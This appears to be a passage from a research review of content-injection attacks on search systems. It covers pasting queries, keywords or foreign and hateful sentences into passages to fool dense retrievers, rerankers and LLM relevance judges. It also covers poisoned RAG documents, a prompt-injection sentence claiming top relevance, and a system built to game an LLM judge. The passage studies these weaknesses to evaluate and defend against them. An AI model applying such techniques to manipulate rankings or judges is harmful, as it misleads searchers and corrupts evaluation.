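| Arctic-base | 0.6 / 4.3 | 16.3 / 42.5 | 1.0 / 8.5 | 30.5 / 63.3 | 8.9 / 56.1 | 2.5 / 32.2 |
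| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 8.9 / 35.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 | 0.4 / 62.5 | 0.2 / 42.9 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 10.5 / 33.8 | 32.8 / 65.6 | 0.4 / 57.3 | 0.4 / 34.8 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 16.7 / 44.5 | 39.0 / 72.8 | 0.0 / 42.1 | 0.0 / 29.1 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 4.5 / 21.9 | 23.3 / 51.8 | 7.2 / 74.4 | 3.1 / 55.9 |

Repeating the query helped the attacker against every model. With BGE-large and scrambled passages, one copy of the query put 3.5% of the passages in first place and 18.6% in the top five. Most of the gain came from adding a second copy, which raised these rates to 29.1% and 62.7%. A third copy raised them to 38.6% and 73.4%.

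Keyword injection followed the same pattern but succeeded less often. Three sets of keywords brought 41.9% of the scrambled passages and 15.1% of the random ones into BGE-large's top five, compared with 73.4% and 34.0% for three copies of the full query. The keywords are shorter than the query, so adding less text may explain part of the gap.

Inserting a second foreign sentence made the attack less effective. BGE-large's rates fell from 8.7% to 3.5% and from 56.3% to 34.6%, and R@5 fell for all nine models.

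### An idealised mixture of vectors

Some arithmetic shows why adding one unrelated sentence lowers a passage's score so little. Suppose the vector of the mixed passage is the weighted average of the vectors of the original text and the added sentence. Real models do not work this way, since every word can affect how the network processes every other word, but this simplification captures the main effect.

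Let q be the query, d the relevant text and u the unrelated text, each with a vector of length 1. If the unrelated text makes up a share a of the passage, the mixed vector is m = (1 − a)d + au, and

cos(q, m) = [ (1 − a) · cos(q, d) + a · cos(q, u) ] / ‖m‖

‖m‖ = √[ (1 − a)² + a² + 2a(1 − a) · cos(d, u) ]

Suppose the query and the relevant text have a cosine of 0.85, and the unrelated text has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them. If unrelated text makes up 20% of the passage, the numerator of the passage's cosine with the query drops from 0.85 to 0.70. But the two parts point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the mixed vector is also shorter, with a length of 0.84, and the cosine falls by only 0.02, to 0.70 / 0.84 = 0.83. At 40%, the numerator is 0.55, the length is 0.75 and the cosine is 0.73.

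The same formula applies to query injection. The added text is the query itself, so its cosine with the query is 1. If the query makes up 20% of the text, the formula gives a cosine of 0.28 / 0.84 = 0.33.

| Share of added text | Unrelated text added to a relevant passage | Query added to an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
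| 60% | 0.53 | 0.85 |

One sentence added to an average MS MARCO passage makes up about 22% of the resulting text, and two make up about 36%. In the idealised case, the first sentence has almost no negative effect but the second starts to have one, which fits the drop that Tamber and Lin measured.

The mixture can also explain why a foreign sentence sometimes lifts a passage above its clean original. If the sentence had a cosine of 0.19 with the query instead of 0.1, and still 0.1 with the relevant text, the 20% mixture would score 0.851, slightly more than the original's 0.85. Chance differences of that size are common. *Someone Hid It* compared 240 texts on 24 topics using a retriever built on the language model Qwen1.5-7B. For the 16 topics whose results appear in the main text, cosines ranged from −0.09 to 0.72 with texts on other topics and from 0.32 to 0.94 with texts on the same topic.

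However, the mixture model greatly underpredicts the success of query injection. Adding three copies of a six-word query to a 58-word passage makes the query 24% of the text, for a predicted cosine of about 0.38. The query would have to make up 60% of the text to reach 0.85, the cosine of a good answer. Yet with BGE-large, three copies moved 12% of random passages to first place, so the query's words must count for more than their share of the text.

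Scrambled passages fit the calculation even less well. With most models, inserting the query worked more often in nonsense than in ordinary prose, though MiniLM was the main exception. Tamber and Lin hypothesize, but did not test, that the injected query dominates because a string of random words has no clear meaning of its own. In the mixture calculation, if nonsense carried half the weight of ordinary prose, a 24% share of query text would act like 38%, and the cosine would rise from 0.38 to 0.59.

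### Exact words and repeated names

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found several biases that would give query words extra weight. They used a dataset of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts such as where a person was born. They turned each fact into a question and used the article to make two versions of a document that differed in one respect. They compared the two versions' scores over 250 questions.

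One bias favours literal matches. A document scored higher if it wrote a name exactly as the question did than if it used another form, such as a city's full name instead of its initials. The difference was many times larger than chance would produce. Pasting the whole query into a document is the extreme case, since every word matches.

A second bias favors repetition. Scores rose the more often a document mentioned the person or thing in the question, even when the extra mentions added nothing to the answer. Scores fell as the document grew longer, which Fayyaz and colleagues call a "pollution effect" and explain by the mixture described above.

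They then combined the biases in a deliberately harsh test. One question asked who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The foil document repeated the game's title and said its reviews were mixed, without naming a publisher. The other document named the publisher, Ubisoft, in a single sentence surrounded by text about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, six ordinary retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. The figure was 7.6% for ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model.

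These percentages exaggerate the problem for normal search. Eight unrelated sentences surrounded the one with the answer, and the idealised mixture predicts a cosine of only 0.20 when the answer makes up so little of the text. In a milder comparison, both documents opened with a sentence about the right subject but only one contained the answer, and most of the retrievers scored that one higher. Still, the foil resembles what an attacker writes in keyword injection, because it opens with the right names and doesn't give the answer.

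Fayyaz and colleagues also tested how the error affects RAG. They added a false answer to the foil, and the retrievers scored this poisoned document above the one with the true answer every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the document with the true answer. With the poisoned document, its accuracy was lower than with no document.

### Where the added text goes

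Tamber and Lin's results on position mostly agree with the earlier work on adverts and pasted queries. An inserted sentence hurt a passage's ranking less at the end of the passage than at the start. Moving it to the end raised R@5 from 34.2% to 59.6% for BGE-base, from 66.4% to 83.7% for E5-sup and from 42.1% to 88.0% for MonoT5-large. MonoT5-base ranked 0.4% of the altered passages first when the sentence came at the start and 16.7% when it came at the end.

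Pasted queries generally worked best at the start of a passage. With MiniLM, one copy of the query put 36.9% of random passages in the top five when placed at the start, 21.2% in the middle and 15.1% at the end. RankT5-base was an exception, with 8.5% at the start and 17.9% in the middle. With E5-unsup, whether the start or the end worked better depended on the type of passage. In random passages, a query at the end succeeded twice as often as one at the start (37.3% against 18.4%), but in scrambled passages the start was far better (43.1% against 9.7%).

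Newer models show position effects too. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, built a benchmark of 310 datasets in ten languages and tested ten embedding models on it, among them Qwen3-Embedding and NV-Embed-v2. Each question has its answer in a known place in one document, and Zeng and colleagues divided documents into 20 zones from beginning to end. Their index of sensitivity to position is

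PSI = 1 − (worst zone's score / best zone's score)

where the score measures how near the top the right document ranks. A PSI of 0.12 means that a model does 12% worse when the answer is in its worst zone than when it is in its best.

The ten models averaged 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for documents of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. The largest Qwen3-Embedding model rose from 0.12 to 0.34. MS MARCO passages are at the very short end of this range, so placement should matter more to an attacker who works with full web pages than it does in Tamber and Lin's results.

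Most of the models did best when the answer came early, but NV-Embed-v2 did best when it came late, so an attacker who always puts the query first would be using the wrong end for that model. *Someone Hid It* added optimised tokens to documents, tested them on Google's EmbeddingGemma, and found that they had more effect at the beginning and the end than in the middle.

Zeng and colleagues saw no clear link between these differences and a model's size or how it combines its tokens into one vector. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, traced much of the effect to training. They trained eight language models as retrievers on artificial datasets with the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of the documents. The models generally came to favour the position their training data had favoured. When all positions were equally represented,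 sensitivity to position fell by 56% to 87%. MS MARCO, which many retrievers are trained on, has most of its relevant text near the beginning.

Balanced training data would reduce what an attacker gains from placement, but it would not stop the basic dilution in the mixture calculation, which does not depend on position. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) discusses an alternative that corrects the weight of each part of a document inside a trained model. This responds to earlier work, which found that the opening of a document has too much influence on its vector and later parts have too little.

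In Tamber and Lin's tests, position mattered more for rerankers than for retrievers. Moving the foreign sentence from start to end raised R@5 by 17 to 28 percentage points for the retrievers and by 23 to 46 points for the rerankers. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models which process query and passage together may be less sensitive to position. The two findings need not conflict, since Tamber and Lin's rerankers sorted far fewer candidates, and a given change in score may have moved a passage past a different share of the other candidates.

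### Larger models and hateful sentences

Tamber and Lin observe that the larger of two related models often has the higher attack success rate. Their figures support this only for some attacks, and two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. With a foreign sentence at the start, 56.3% of the altered passages reached BGE-large's top five and 34.2% reached BGE-base's. With three copies of the query in random passages, the rates were 34.0% for BGE-large and 42.9% for BGE-base. Foreign sentences succeeded less often against MonoT5-large than against MonoT5-base (42.1% against 57.3%), but queries in scrambled passages succeeded more often (72.8% against 65.6%).

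Training on relevance labels made a more visible difference between the two E5 models, but it gave no general protection. Pasting the query once into random passages put 18.4% of them in E5-unsup's top five and none in E5-sup's. With three copies, however, E5-sup was the easier target, at 46.8% against 37.5%, and foreign sentences also got past it more often.

The content of the inserted sentence might also have mattered, and a search company presumably cares more about hate speech than about a random sentence. For the first version of the paper, Tamber and Lin inserted toxic statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hateful text, at the start of relevant passages. R@5 was higher than with random sentences for all nine models. It rose from 56.3% to 79.4% for BGE-large and from 74.4% to 90.3% for RankT5-base.

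None of the models penalised hateful content enough to keep it out, but the comparison doesn't show that they favour hateful text. The two sets of sentences differed in length, and Tamber and Lin suspect that this caused at least part of the gap. A shorter insertion takes up less of the passage and so, by the mixture calculation, lowers the passage's score less.

### What a high R@5 shows

In the main sentence tests, the clean original stays in the collection. If it scores far above its rivals, the altered copy can lose much of its score and still come second. A high R@5 therefore shows in part that near-copies get similar scores, and a search engine that removes duplicates might remove one of them before showing results. R@1 is the stronger evidence, and for retrievers it ranged from 2.5% to 9.9% with the foreign sentence at the start and from 6.8% to 23.1% with it at the end.

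Tamber and Lin's tests with passages written by GPT-4o avoid making an altered passage compete with a near-copy of itself. Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o for a perfectly relevant passage of about 50, 100 or 200 words, put one random sentence at its start, and ranked the result against the real passages. The clean GPT-4o text was not in the collection.

| Model | R@1, top-ranked real passage | R@1, GPT-4o, 50 words | R@1, GPT-4o, 100 words | R@1, GPT-4o, 200 words | R@5, top-ranked real passage | R@5, GPT-4o, 50 words | R@5, GPT-4o, 100 words | R@5, GPT-4o, 200 words |
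|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 2.5 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 23.7 | 34.2 | 49.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| BGE-large | 8.7 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| E5-sup | 9.9 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 27.6 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 72.6 | 63.9 |
| E5-unsup | 3.5 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 19.0 | 33.2 | 26.0 | 37.5 | 46.8 |
| Arctic-base | 8.9 | 27.2 | 36.1 | 40.6 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| MiniLM | 0.4 | 35.5 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 74.8 |
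| MonoT5-base | 0.4 | 32.6 | 35.5 | 30.3 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| MonoT5-large | 0.0 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 60.2 | 64.9 | 69.3 |
| RankT5-base | 7.2 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 74.4 | 81.9 | 84.1 | 90.1 |

With 50-word passages, slightly shorter than the average real passage, eight of the nine models ranked between 20% and 47% of the altered texts first. This attack is also more realistic because it requires no knowledge of the target's rankings. Much of the rise in R@1 probably comes from the missing twin. R@5 changed less, and at 50 words it fell for E5-unsup and Arctic-base.

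Longer GPT-4o passages usually did somewhat better, although E5-sup fell back at 200 words. The mixture predicts the general improvement because one sentence makes up a smaller share of a longer passage. Tamber and Lin also suggest that generated passages rank well partly because their text is complete and coherent.

Another possible reason is that retrievers score machine-written text higher regardless of its content. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. The score runs from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written). A list with machine-written passages in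 first and third place and human-written ones in the other three scores −0.017.

Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the machine-written versions in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, though not always by a significant margin. The preference persisted when Huang and colleagues lengthened the machine-written passages, which had tended to be shorter. This preference seems to come from the training labels. The passages that annotators marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more fluent on average than the rest, so a model can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, and machine-written text is fluent. However, fluency is only weakly linked to any single passage's score, with a correlation of about −0.02 to −0.03 between a text's improbability and its score.

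This explanation fits Tamber and Lin's retrievers poorly. Huang and colleagues found mixed results for general-purpose embedding models, including BGE and E5. On the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries, which Tamber and Lin also used, BGE scored −0.017 and 0.057 and E5 scored 0.015 and 0.012, none significantly different from zero. The unsupervised E5 leaned towards human-written text on the 2020 queries, and of the five retrievers it also gained least in R@1 from 50-word GPT-4o passages. A bias towards machine-written text may have added to some of the success rates but is unlikely to explain most of them. Huang and colleagues did not test rerankers.

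### Passages that are already close, and queries that are claims

The effect of inserting a query depends heavily on where the passage already ranks. When Tamber and Lin put one copy of the query at the start of passages that ranked fifth, 54.6% of them reached first place with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large, and all of them stayed in the top five. The same insertion moved only 0.0% of random passages to first place with BGE-large and 4.5% with MonoT5-large. A site owner with a decent page on the right topic can therefore expect a large benefit from an edit that would barely help an unrelated page.

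Some BEIR collections were far easier to attack than MS MARCO. The figures are R@1 / R@5 in per cent, with one copy of the query at the start. The DBPedia figures come from the first version of the paper.

| Collection | Random passage, BGE-large | Random passage, MonoT5-large | Scrambled passage, BGE-large | Scrambled passage, MonoT5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 (MS MARCO) | 0.0 / 0.9 | 4.2 / 27.4 | 2.8 / 17.7 | 14.0 / 51.2 |
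| TREC 2020 (MS MARCO) | 0.0 / 1.9 | 4.8 / 24.1 | 4.1 / 19.3 | 18.9 / 39.3 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 18.1 / 29.2 | 98.9 / 100 | 91.7 / 98.4 | 99.9 / 100 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 18.1 / 42.3 | 85.2 / 100 | 85.6 / 99.5 | 93.2 / 100 |
| FiQA (finance) | 2.8 / 6.8 | 74.6 / 95.0 | 48.1 / 75.4 | 88.6 / 99.0 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 3.5 / 6.8 | 50.8 / 82.3 | 34.5 / 57.9 | 62.3 / 87.1 |
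| DBPedia (encyclopedia) | 0.4 / 2.2 | 30.2 / 59.5 | 12.3 / 31.6 | 46.4 / 75.8 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.2 / 1.6 | 14.8 / 25.2 | 34.4 / 49.6 | 26.0 / 49.2 |

The two collections with the highest rates are the ones whose queries are claims, which Tamber and Lin point to as the likely reason. A plausible explanation is that a passage relevant to a claim may state it in nearly the same words, while the best passage for a question states an answer, which is worded differently from the question. A passage that opens with the claim is then as close to the query as any text can be. A claim also tends to be longer than a web query, so it takes up more of the passage.

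Collection size cannot be the main explanation, since the attack did about equally well on Climate-FEVER and SciFact, even though Climate-FEVER has about a thousand times as many passages. Size may still contribute on other datasets, such as FiQA. Its queries are mostly questions, but its 57,638 passages include fewer strong answers to overtake than MS MARCO's. Quoting a single success rate for query injection is risky because, with the same reranker and the same edit, the share of random passages in first place ranged from about 4% to 99% across datasets.

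### The candidate list and newer models

The reranker figures apply only when the attack passage is already among the candidates, which is less certain when the first stage is an embedding model instead of BM25. Only 1.4% of random passages with one copy of the query reached BGE-large's top five, and the published rates do not cover its top hundred. MonoT5-large's 25.6% for the same kind of passage is therefore not a reliable estimate of the attack's success against a system that uses the two models in sequence.

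The reranker gives such a system a second chance to reject a promoted passage, but it cannot restore a document that an attack has kept from reaching it. *Someone Hid It* tested an attack that pushes a relevant document out of the results by adding ten tokens to its end. On two combinations of retriever and reranker, search quality still fell in nearly every comparison.

The nine models in *Illusions of Relevance* date from 2020 to 2024, and retrievers built on large language models have since become common. *Someone Hid It* tests seven of them with questions on economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The attack lowered the share of relevant documents in the top 50 from 0.442 to 0.375 for the model built on Qwen1.5-7B. The share fell by between 0.011 and 0.042 for five others. It barely changed for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 retriever, going from 0.333 to 0.329.

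*Someone Hid It* suggests that Alibaba may have trained Qwen3-Embedding to resist inserted text. This is a guess based on the result, and another result in the paper is evidence against general resistance. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model the actual query and asked it to write text that would push the document down. The text instead raised the average share of relevant documents in the top 50 for all seven retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding, where it rose from 0.333 to 0.362. This is probably because the language model wrote about the subject of the query despite instructions to lead away from it.

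So the one retriever that withstood the optimised tokens still ranked documents higher when query-related text was added. Those documents were already relevant, so they are more like the passages in fifth place than the random ones. *Someone Hid It* includes only a very small test on an irrelevant document. It picked one document at random from the economics collection and reversed its attack to promote it. The share of the collection's queries for which the document reached the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. Unlike Tamber and Lin's pasted queries, that attack did not use the wording of the queries. Neither *Someone Hid It* nor *PosIR* tried pasting a whole query into an unrelated passage on the newer models.

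## 2024 to 2026: whether query words fool LLM relevance judges

Pasting a query into unrelated text works much less well against strong LLM relevance judges than against retrievers and rerankers. In December 2024, Alaofi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given a minimal prompt, graded about 26% of passages made of random words as perfectly relevant when they contained the query. GPT-4o did far better, and Tamber and Lin later measured rates close to zero for it. In tests from 2026, small open models ranged from fairly robust to very vulnerable.

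### Why search engines and researchers use LLM judges

Search companies need relevance labels to compare versions of their systems and train their rankers. The best labels come from the searchers themselves, but few will supply them, so companies pay other people to guess which results are relevant. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that these labellers often misread what the searcher wanted, and that hiring more labellers does not correct a shared misunderstanding. For example, when someone types a company's name to reach its website, labellers who miss this purpose mark the website as irrelevant.

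Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft describe an alternative from the company's search engine, Bing. They collected a small set of careful feedback from real searchers, tested LLMs and prompts against it, and used the combination that best agreed with the feedback to label at scale. The LLM's labels matched the searchers' preferences better than those of any group of human labellers they studied, including trained and closely monitored ones. But accuracy changed unpredictably when they paraphrased the prompt, so they still want people to supply a core of reliable labels.

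Thomas says in a conference talk, *Using Language Models for Relevance Labelling*, that Bing uses GPT-4 for labelling at web scale, with human oversight, and that the labels train "notably better rankers".

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, rebuilt Bing's method as open software with GPT-4o, and TREC's 2024 RAG track adopted it. They checked its labels against human ones from five years of the Deep Learning track with Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

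κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and an assessor agree on 70 of 100 passages and chance would give 50, κ is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. UMBRELA's κ was 0.31 to 0.37 on the four grades and 0.42 to 0.50 on relevant versus not relevant. GPT-4o matched the assessor's grade on about 75% of the passages graded 0, but on only about 50%, 30% and 45% of those graded 1, 2 and 3. Some disagreements look like human errors. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, an assessor gave the top grade to a description of the Thai flag, and GPT-4o gave it a 0.

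Agreement was much stronger when Upadhyay and colleagues used the labels to rank whole search systems. The usual measure for this is Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, it is

τ = 1 − 2s

where s is the share of pairs of systems that the two sets of labels put in opposite orders. UMBRELA's τ was between 0.87 and 0.94, so human and LLM labels disagreed about only 3% to 6% of the pairs.

A judge can be mediocre at grading single passages and still rank systems well, because each system's score averages over many passages. Errors that affect all systems alike do not change their order. Content injection affects systems unequally because it raises the grades of passages that contain the injected text, which favours the systems that retrieve them.

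### The dispute over replacing human assessors

A group that included UMBRELA's developers tested replacing human judges entirely with UMBRELA on the 2024 RAG track, where 75 systems each ranked 100 passages for 301 queries. The system rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and on human labels correlated at τ = 0.89. The group concluded that the automatic labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well systems do. It also found that letting people help the LLM did not bring its results any closer to fully manual ones, so the extra human work had no obvious benefit.

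Later summaries of the evidence also find considerable agreement between LLM and human labels. According to *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), LLM labels often align closely with human ones and largely preserve comparisons between systems, and LLMs are often more self-consistent than human annotators. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work in which LLM labels ranked systems much as human labels did on measures that reward relevant results near the top, but not on the share of the top ten results that are relevant or the share of all relevant documents that reach the top ten.

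The opponents do not dispute the overall correlation. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli and colleagues got a τ of 0.86 with the older GPT-3.5 but still advised against fully automatic labelling, preferring to have LLMs support human assessors. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue that the concerns behind that advice remain unanswered and add three arguments from the RAG track.

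Clarke and Dietz argue that weak systems inflate the correlation, since any set of labels can separate bad systems from good ones. Among the top 20 systems, τ fell to 0.51, so the two sets of labels ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. Researchers who claim to beat the state of the art need reliable comparisons within that group. But human assessors had judged only 27 of the queries, and Clarke and Dietz concede that noise may explain part of the disagreement.

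They also entered a system they had built to exploit the judge. It pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them and then compare the best ones in pairs, and ranked the passages by the results. The system came 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels.

Finally, they simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to rerank its results. The reranking also improved the systems by human standards, so UMBRELA is a good reranker, but it became useless for evaluating those systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human labels. Among the top five, τ was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order under the two sets of labels.

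Ian Soboroff, a co-author of the comparison that favoured replacement, has made the same objection in principle. Clarke and Dietz quote him as writing that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." If a computer can decide which passages are relevant, it can also rank them by that decision, so checking the decision requires something independent. Clarke and Dietz think only a person who has a use for the information can provide that check.

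Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, ask whether LLM judges reach the right label for the right reason. They prompted LLMs to extract the relevant text from Wikipedia articles for 120 queries, and compared the extracts with all the relevant text that human assessors had highlighted. The extracts often didn't match, particularly when a long article contained only a short relevant passage. Some models accepted too many documents, while larger and newer ones rejected too many. Saha and colleagues conclude that LLMs can greatly reduce human work but cannot replace human assessors. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether LLMs can replace them.

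Much of the disagreement is about whether past agreement predicts future agreement. Supporters have shown that LLM labels rank systems well when few of the systems had adapted to the judge. Opponents expect the rankings to become less reliable once developers know which judge will grade their systems. Content injection raises the same problem with publishers, who can adapt their documents to the judge. Clarke and Dietz cite Alaofi and colleagues' experiments to support their position.

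### Nine judges and two kinds of irrelevant text

Alaofi and colleagues tested nine LLMs: Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, Command-R and Command-R+, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They ran each model with three prompts: the basic prompt, a rationale prompt that asks for an explanation before the grade, and a utility prompt that asks how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report.

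The study first tested the models on 4,222 ordinary passages that seven search systems had retrieved for 129 TREC queries. Most of the stronger models agreed with human assessors on relevance about as well as people agree with one another. When the models were wrong, they mostly rated passages too highly. Human assessors judged 33% of the passages relevant. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o judged 32% relevant, GPT-4 53%, Llama 3 70B 63% and Command-R+ 84%. Among the five best models, a "not relevant" label matched the human verdict 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, while a "relevant" label matched it only 39% to 69% of the time.

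The passages that judges wrongly accepted tended to contain more of the query's words. For GPT-4 with the basic prompt, they contained 80% of them on average, compared with 69% for the passages it correctly rejected. The extra query words may not have caused the errors, since a passage with more of them is probably also closer to answering the query. Alaofi and colleagues therefore inserted query words into two kinds of text that gave no answer.

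They made one passage for each of the 53 queries from 2021, using 100 random words from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English. They also took real passages that both the judge and the human assessors had rejected, aiming for 50 for each combination of model and prompt. Some sets for Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5-turbo fell short because those models had rejected too few of the passages that the assessors rejected. They inserted either the whole query at a random position in each passage or its words separately at random positions.

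The 26% figure comes from GPT-4 with the basic prompt, judging passages of random words with the whole query inserted. That is about 14 of 53 passages, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 16% to 40%. Even 16% would be alarming for meaningless text. Scattering the query words worked less well than keeping the query together, and GPT-4 made fewer of these errors with the other two prompts.

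GPT-4 gave undeserved grades more often to the real passages than to the random words, but with the basic prompt these grades were lower, mostly 1. Search systems had retrieved the passages for the query, so many were presumably near its subject, and pasting in the query may have been enough to make them seem "related". Alaofi and colleagues do not say whether all their rejected passages had a 0 before the insertion. If some had a 1, which their two-way split also counts as not relevant, the insertion caused fewer of these errors than it appears.

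They compared all nine models by mean absolute error (MAE), which here is the average grade, since every passage deserved a 0. Most models made errors, to varying degrees. GPT-4o was highly resilient, especially with random words. The real passages caused more errors than the random words in every model.

GPT-4 tended to make more errors as random-word passages grew from 100 to 200 to 400 words, even though the query appeared only once in each and was therefore more diluted in the longer ones. The other models showed no consistent pattern. GPT-4's trend is the opposite of what the mixture calculation predicts for embedding models, so its errors probably have a different cause.

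Alaofi and colleagues also tried a simple form of prompt injection, adding a sentence at the start of the passage that claimed the passage met the definition of the top grade. This worked less well than adding query words. On random-word passages, all the large models except Command-R+ had an error of exactly 0, and on real non-relevant passages their errors were fairly low. Claude 3 Haiku often failed to produce a usable grade, and the software could not read about half its answers on the random-word passages.

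Picking a judge that agrees well with people helps to avoid ones that are easily fooled, but it isn't enough. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, agreement (κ) had a correlation of −0.678 with the average error on the query-word tests, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in that error (r² = 0.46). For the prompt-injection test, the correlation was −0.582, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The basic prompt, for example, did well on agreement but was substantially more vulnerable.

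These results don't prove that people would do better on the same passages. Alaofi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that matching words influence human assessors too. But a trained assessor seems very unlikely to give the top grade to a hundred random words with a question in the middle.

### Near-zero rates for GPT-4o

Tamber and Lin tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B with the basic prompt, with which GPT-4 had failed most visibly. They ran each judge on 485 passages in each of 20 conditions, which varied the inserted text, its position, the number of copies and the passage type.

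With the full query, GPT-4o gave a grade of 2 or 3 to only one passage, a scrambled one with the query at the end. With keywords, its S@2+ never exceeded 1.0%, or about five passages. Llama-3.1 8B's S@2+ was at most 5.4% in 19 of the 20 conditions and 22.3% in the other, which put the keywords at the end of scrambled passages.

Tamber and Lin call that result odd but do not explain it. All of the roughly 108 passages involved got a 2 rather than a 3. The rate was only 1.2% with keywords at the start of scrambled passages, 1.0% with keywords in the middle, and 4.7% with the full query at the end. It was 0.8% with keywords at the end of real passages. The weakness therefore seems to depend on a particular combination of nonsense, keywords and position, which a test with fewer conditions could easily have missed.

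These low rates do not contradict the 26%, because Tamber and Lin did not test GPT-4. Both studies tested GPT-4o and found that it resists query words in meaningless text. Their Llama models are the same size but from different releases, so the Llama results are less directly comparable.

The choice of base passage also matters. Tamber and Lin's random passages were almost all unrelated to the query, while Alaofi and colleagues' real passages had already appeared in search results for it. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a spammer would succeed with a page on a related subject.

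The studies also count errors differently. Suppose ten passages contain a pasted query and should all be graded 0. One judge gives all ten a 1, while another gives five of them a 2 and the rest a 0. Both judges have an MAE of 1.0, but S@2+ is 0% for the first and 50% for the second, even though the first was wrong on every passage. A near-zero S@2+ therefore shows that a judge rarely called the passages relevant, but it may still have called many of them related.

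An undeserved 1 makes no difference under TREC's two-way split, which treats grades 0 and 1 the same. But it still puts an irrelevant passage ahead of those graded 0 in measures that give partial credit for each grade, or in training data that keeps all four grades.

### Meaning, shared words and the bare query

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested models small enough to run cheaply, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt on the 2019 and 2020 TREC passages. The table shows how often each model graded a passage higher than the human assessor did, and κ on the four grades. Each cell gives the 2019 figure, then the 2020 figure.

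| Model | Overrated, four grades | Overrated, relevant or not | κ, four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.8% / 66.5% | 37.8% / 44.8% | 0.107 / 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7% / 51.1% | 18.8% / 18.6% | 0.163 / 0.149 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2% / 55.1% | 21.5% / 22.3% | 0.150 / 0.140 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47.0% / 44.6% | 20.6% / 23.4% | 0.215 / 0.235 |

On the same two tracks, UMBRELA with GPT-4o had a κ of 0.36 and 0.35, so these judges are considerably weaker. They underrated only 5% to 12% of the passages on the four-grade scale. Part of the imbalance between overrating and underrating arises because assessors gave 68% of the passages in the 2020 set a 0, and any error on those passages has to be an overrating. But Gemma overrated two thirds of all the passages, which is far too many to be occasional errors on passages that could only be overrated.

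The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. Yu and colleagues found that the average probability each model assigned to its chosen grade ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 for passages it wrongly accepted and from 0.90 to 0.99 for those it rightly accepted. Discarding the less confident grades would therefore remove few of the mistakes.

Their most informative experiment separates an answer, the query's words and the query itself, which usually occur together in a relevant passage. They took passages that both the assessors and the models had labelled non-relevant and added one sentence to the front of each.

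- In the meaning condition, the sentence answered the query without using any of its content words. For the egg query, an invented example would be "Six minutes in simmering water leaves the centre runny."
- In the shared-words condition, the sentence listed the query's content words and described them as an example of how words are grouped in text. It had nothing to say about the subject.
- In the bare-query condition, the sentence was the query.

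Most models gave grades of 1 or 2, and hardly ever a 3, when a real answer was at the front. Yu and colleagues see this as a failure to recognise relevance when the words differ. The 1s are clearly too low, but that criticism seems too harsh for at least the 2s, since grade 2 covers an answer surrounded by other material.

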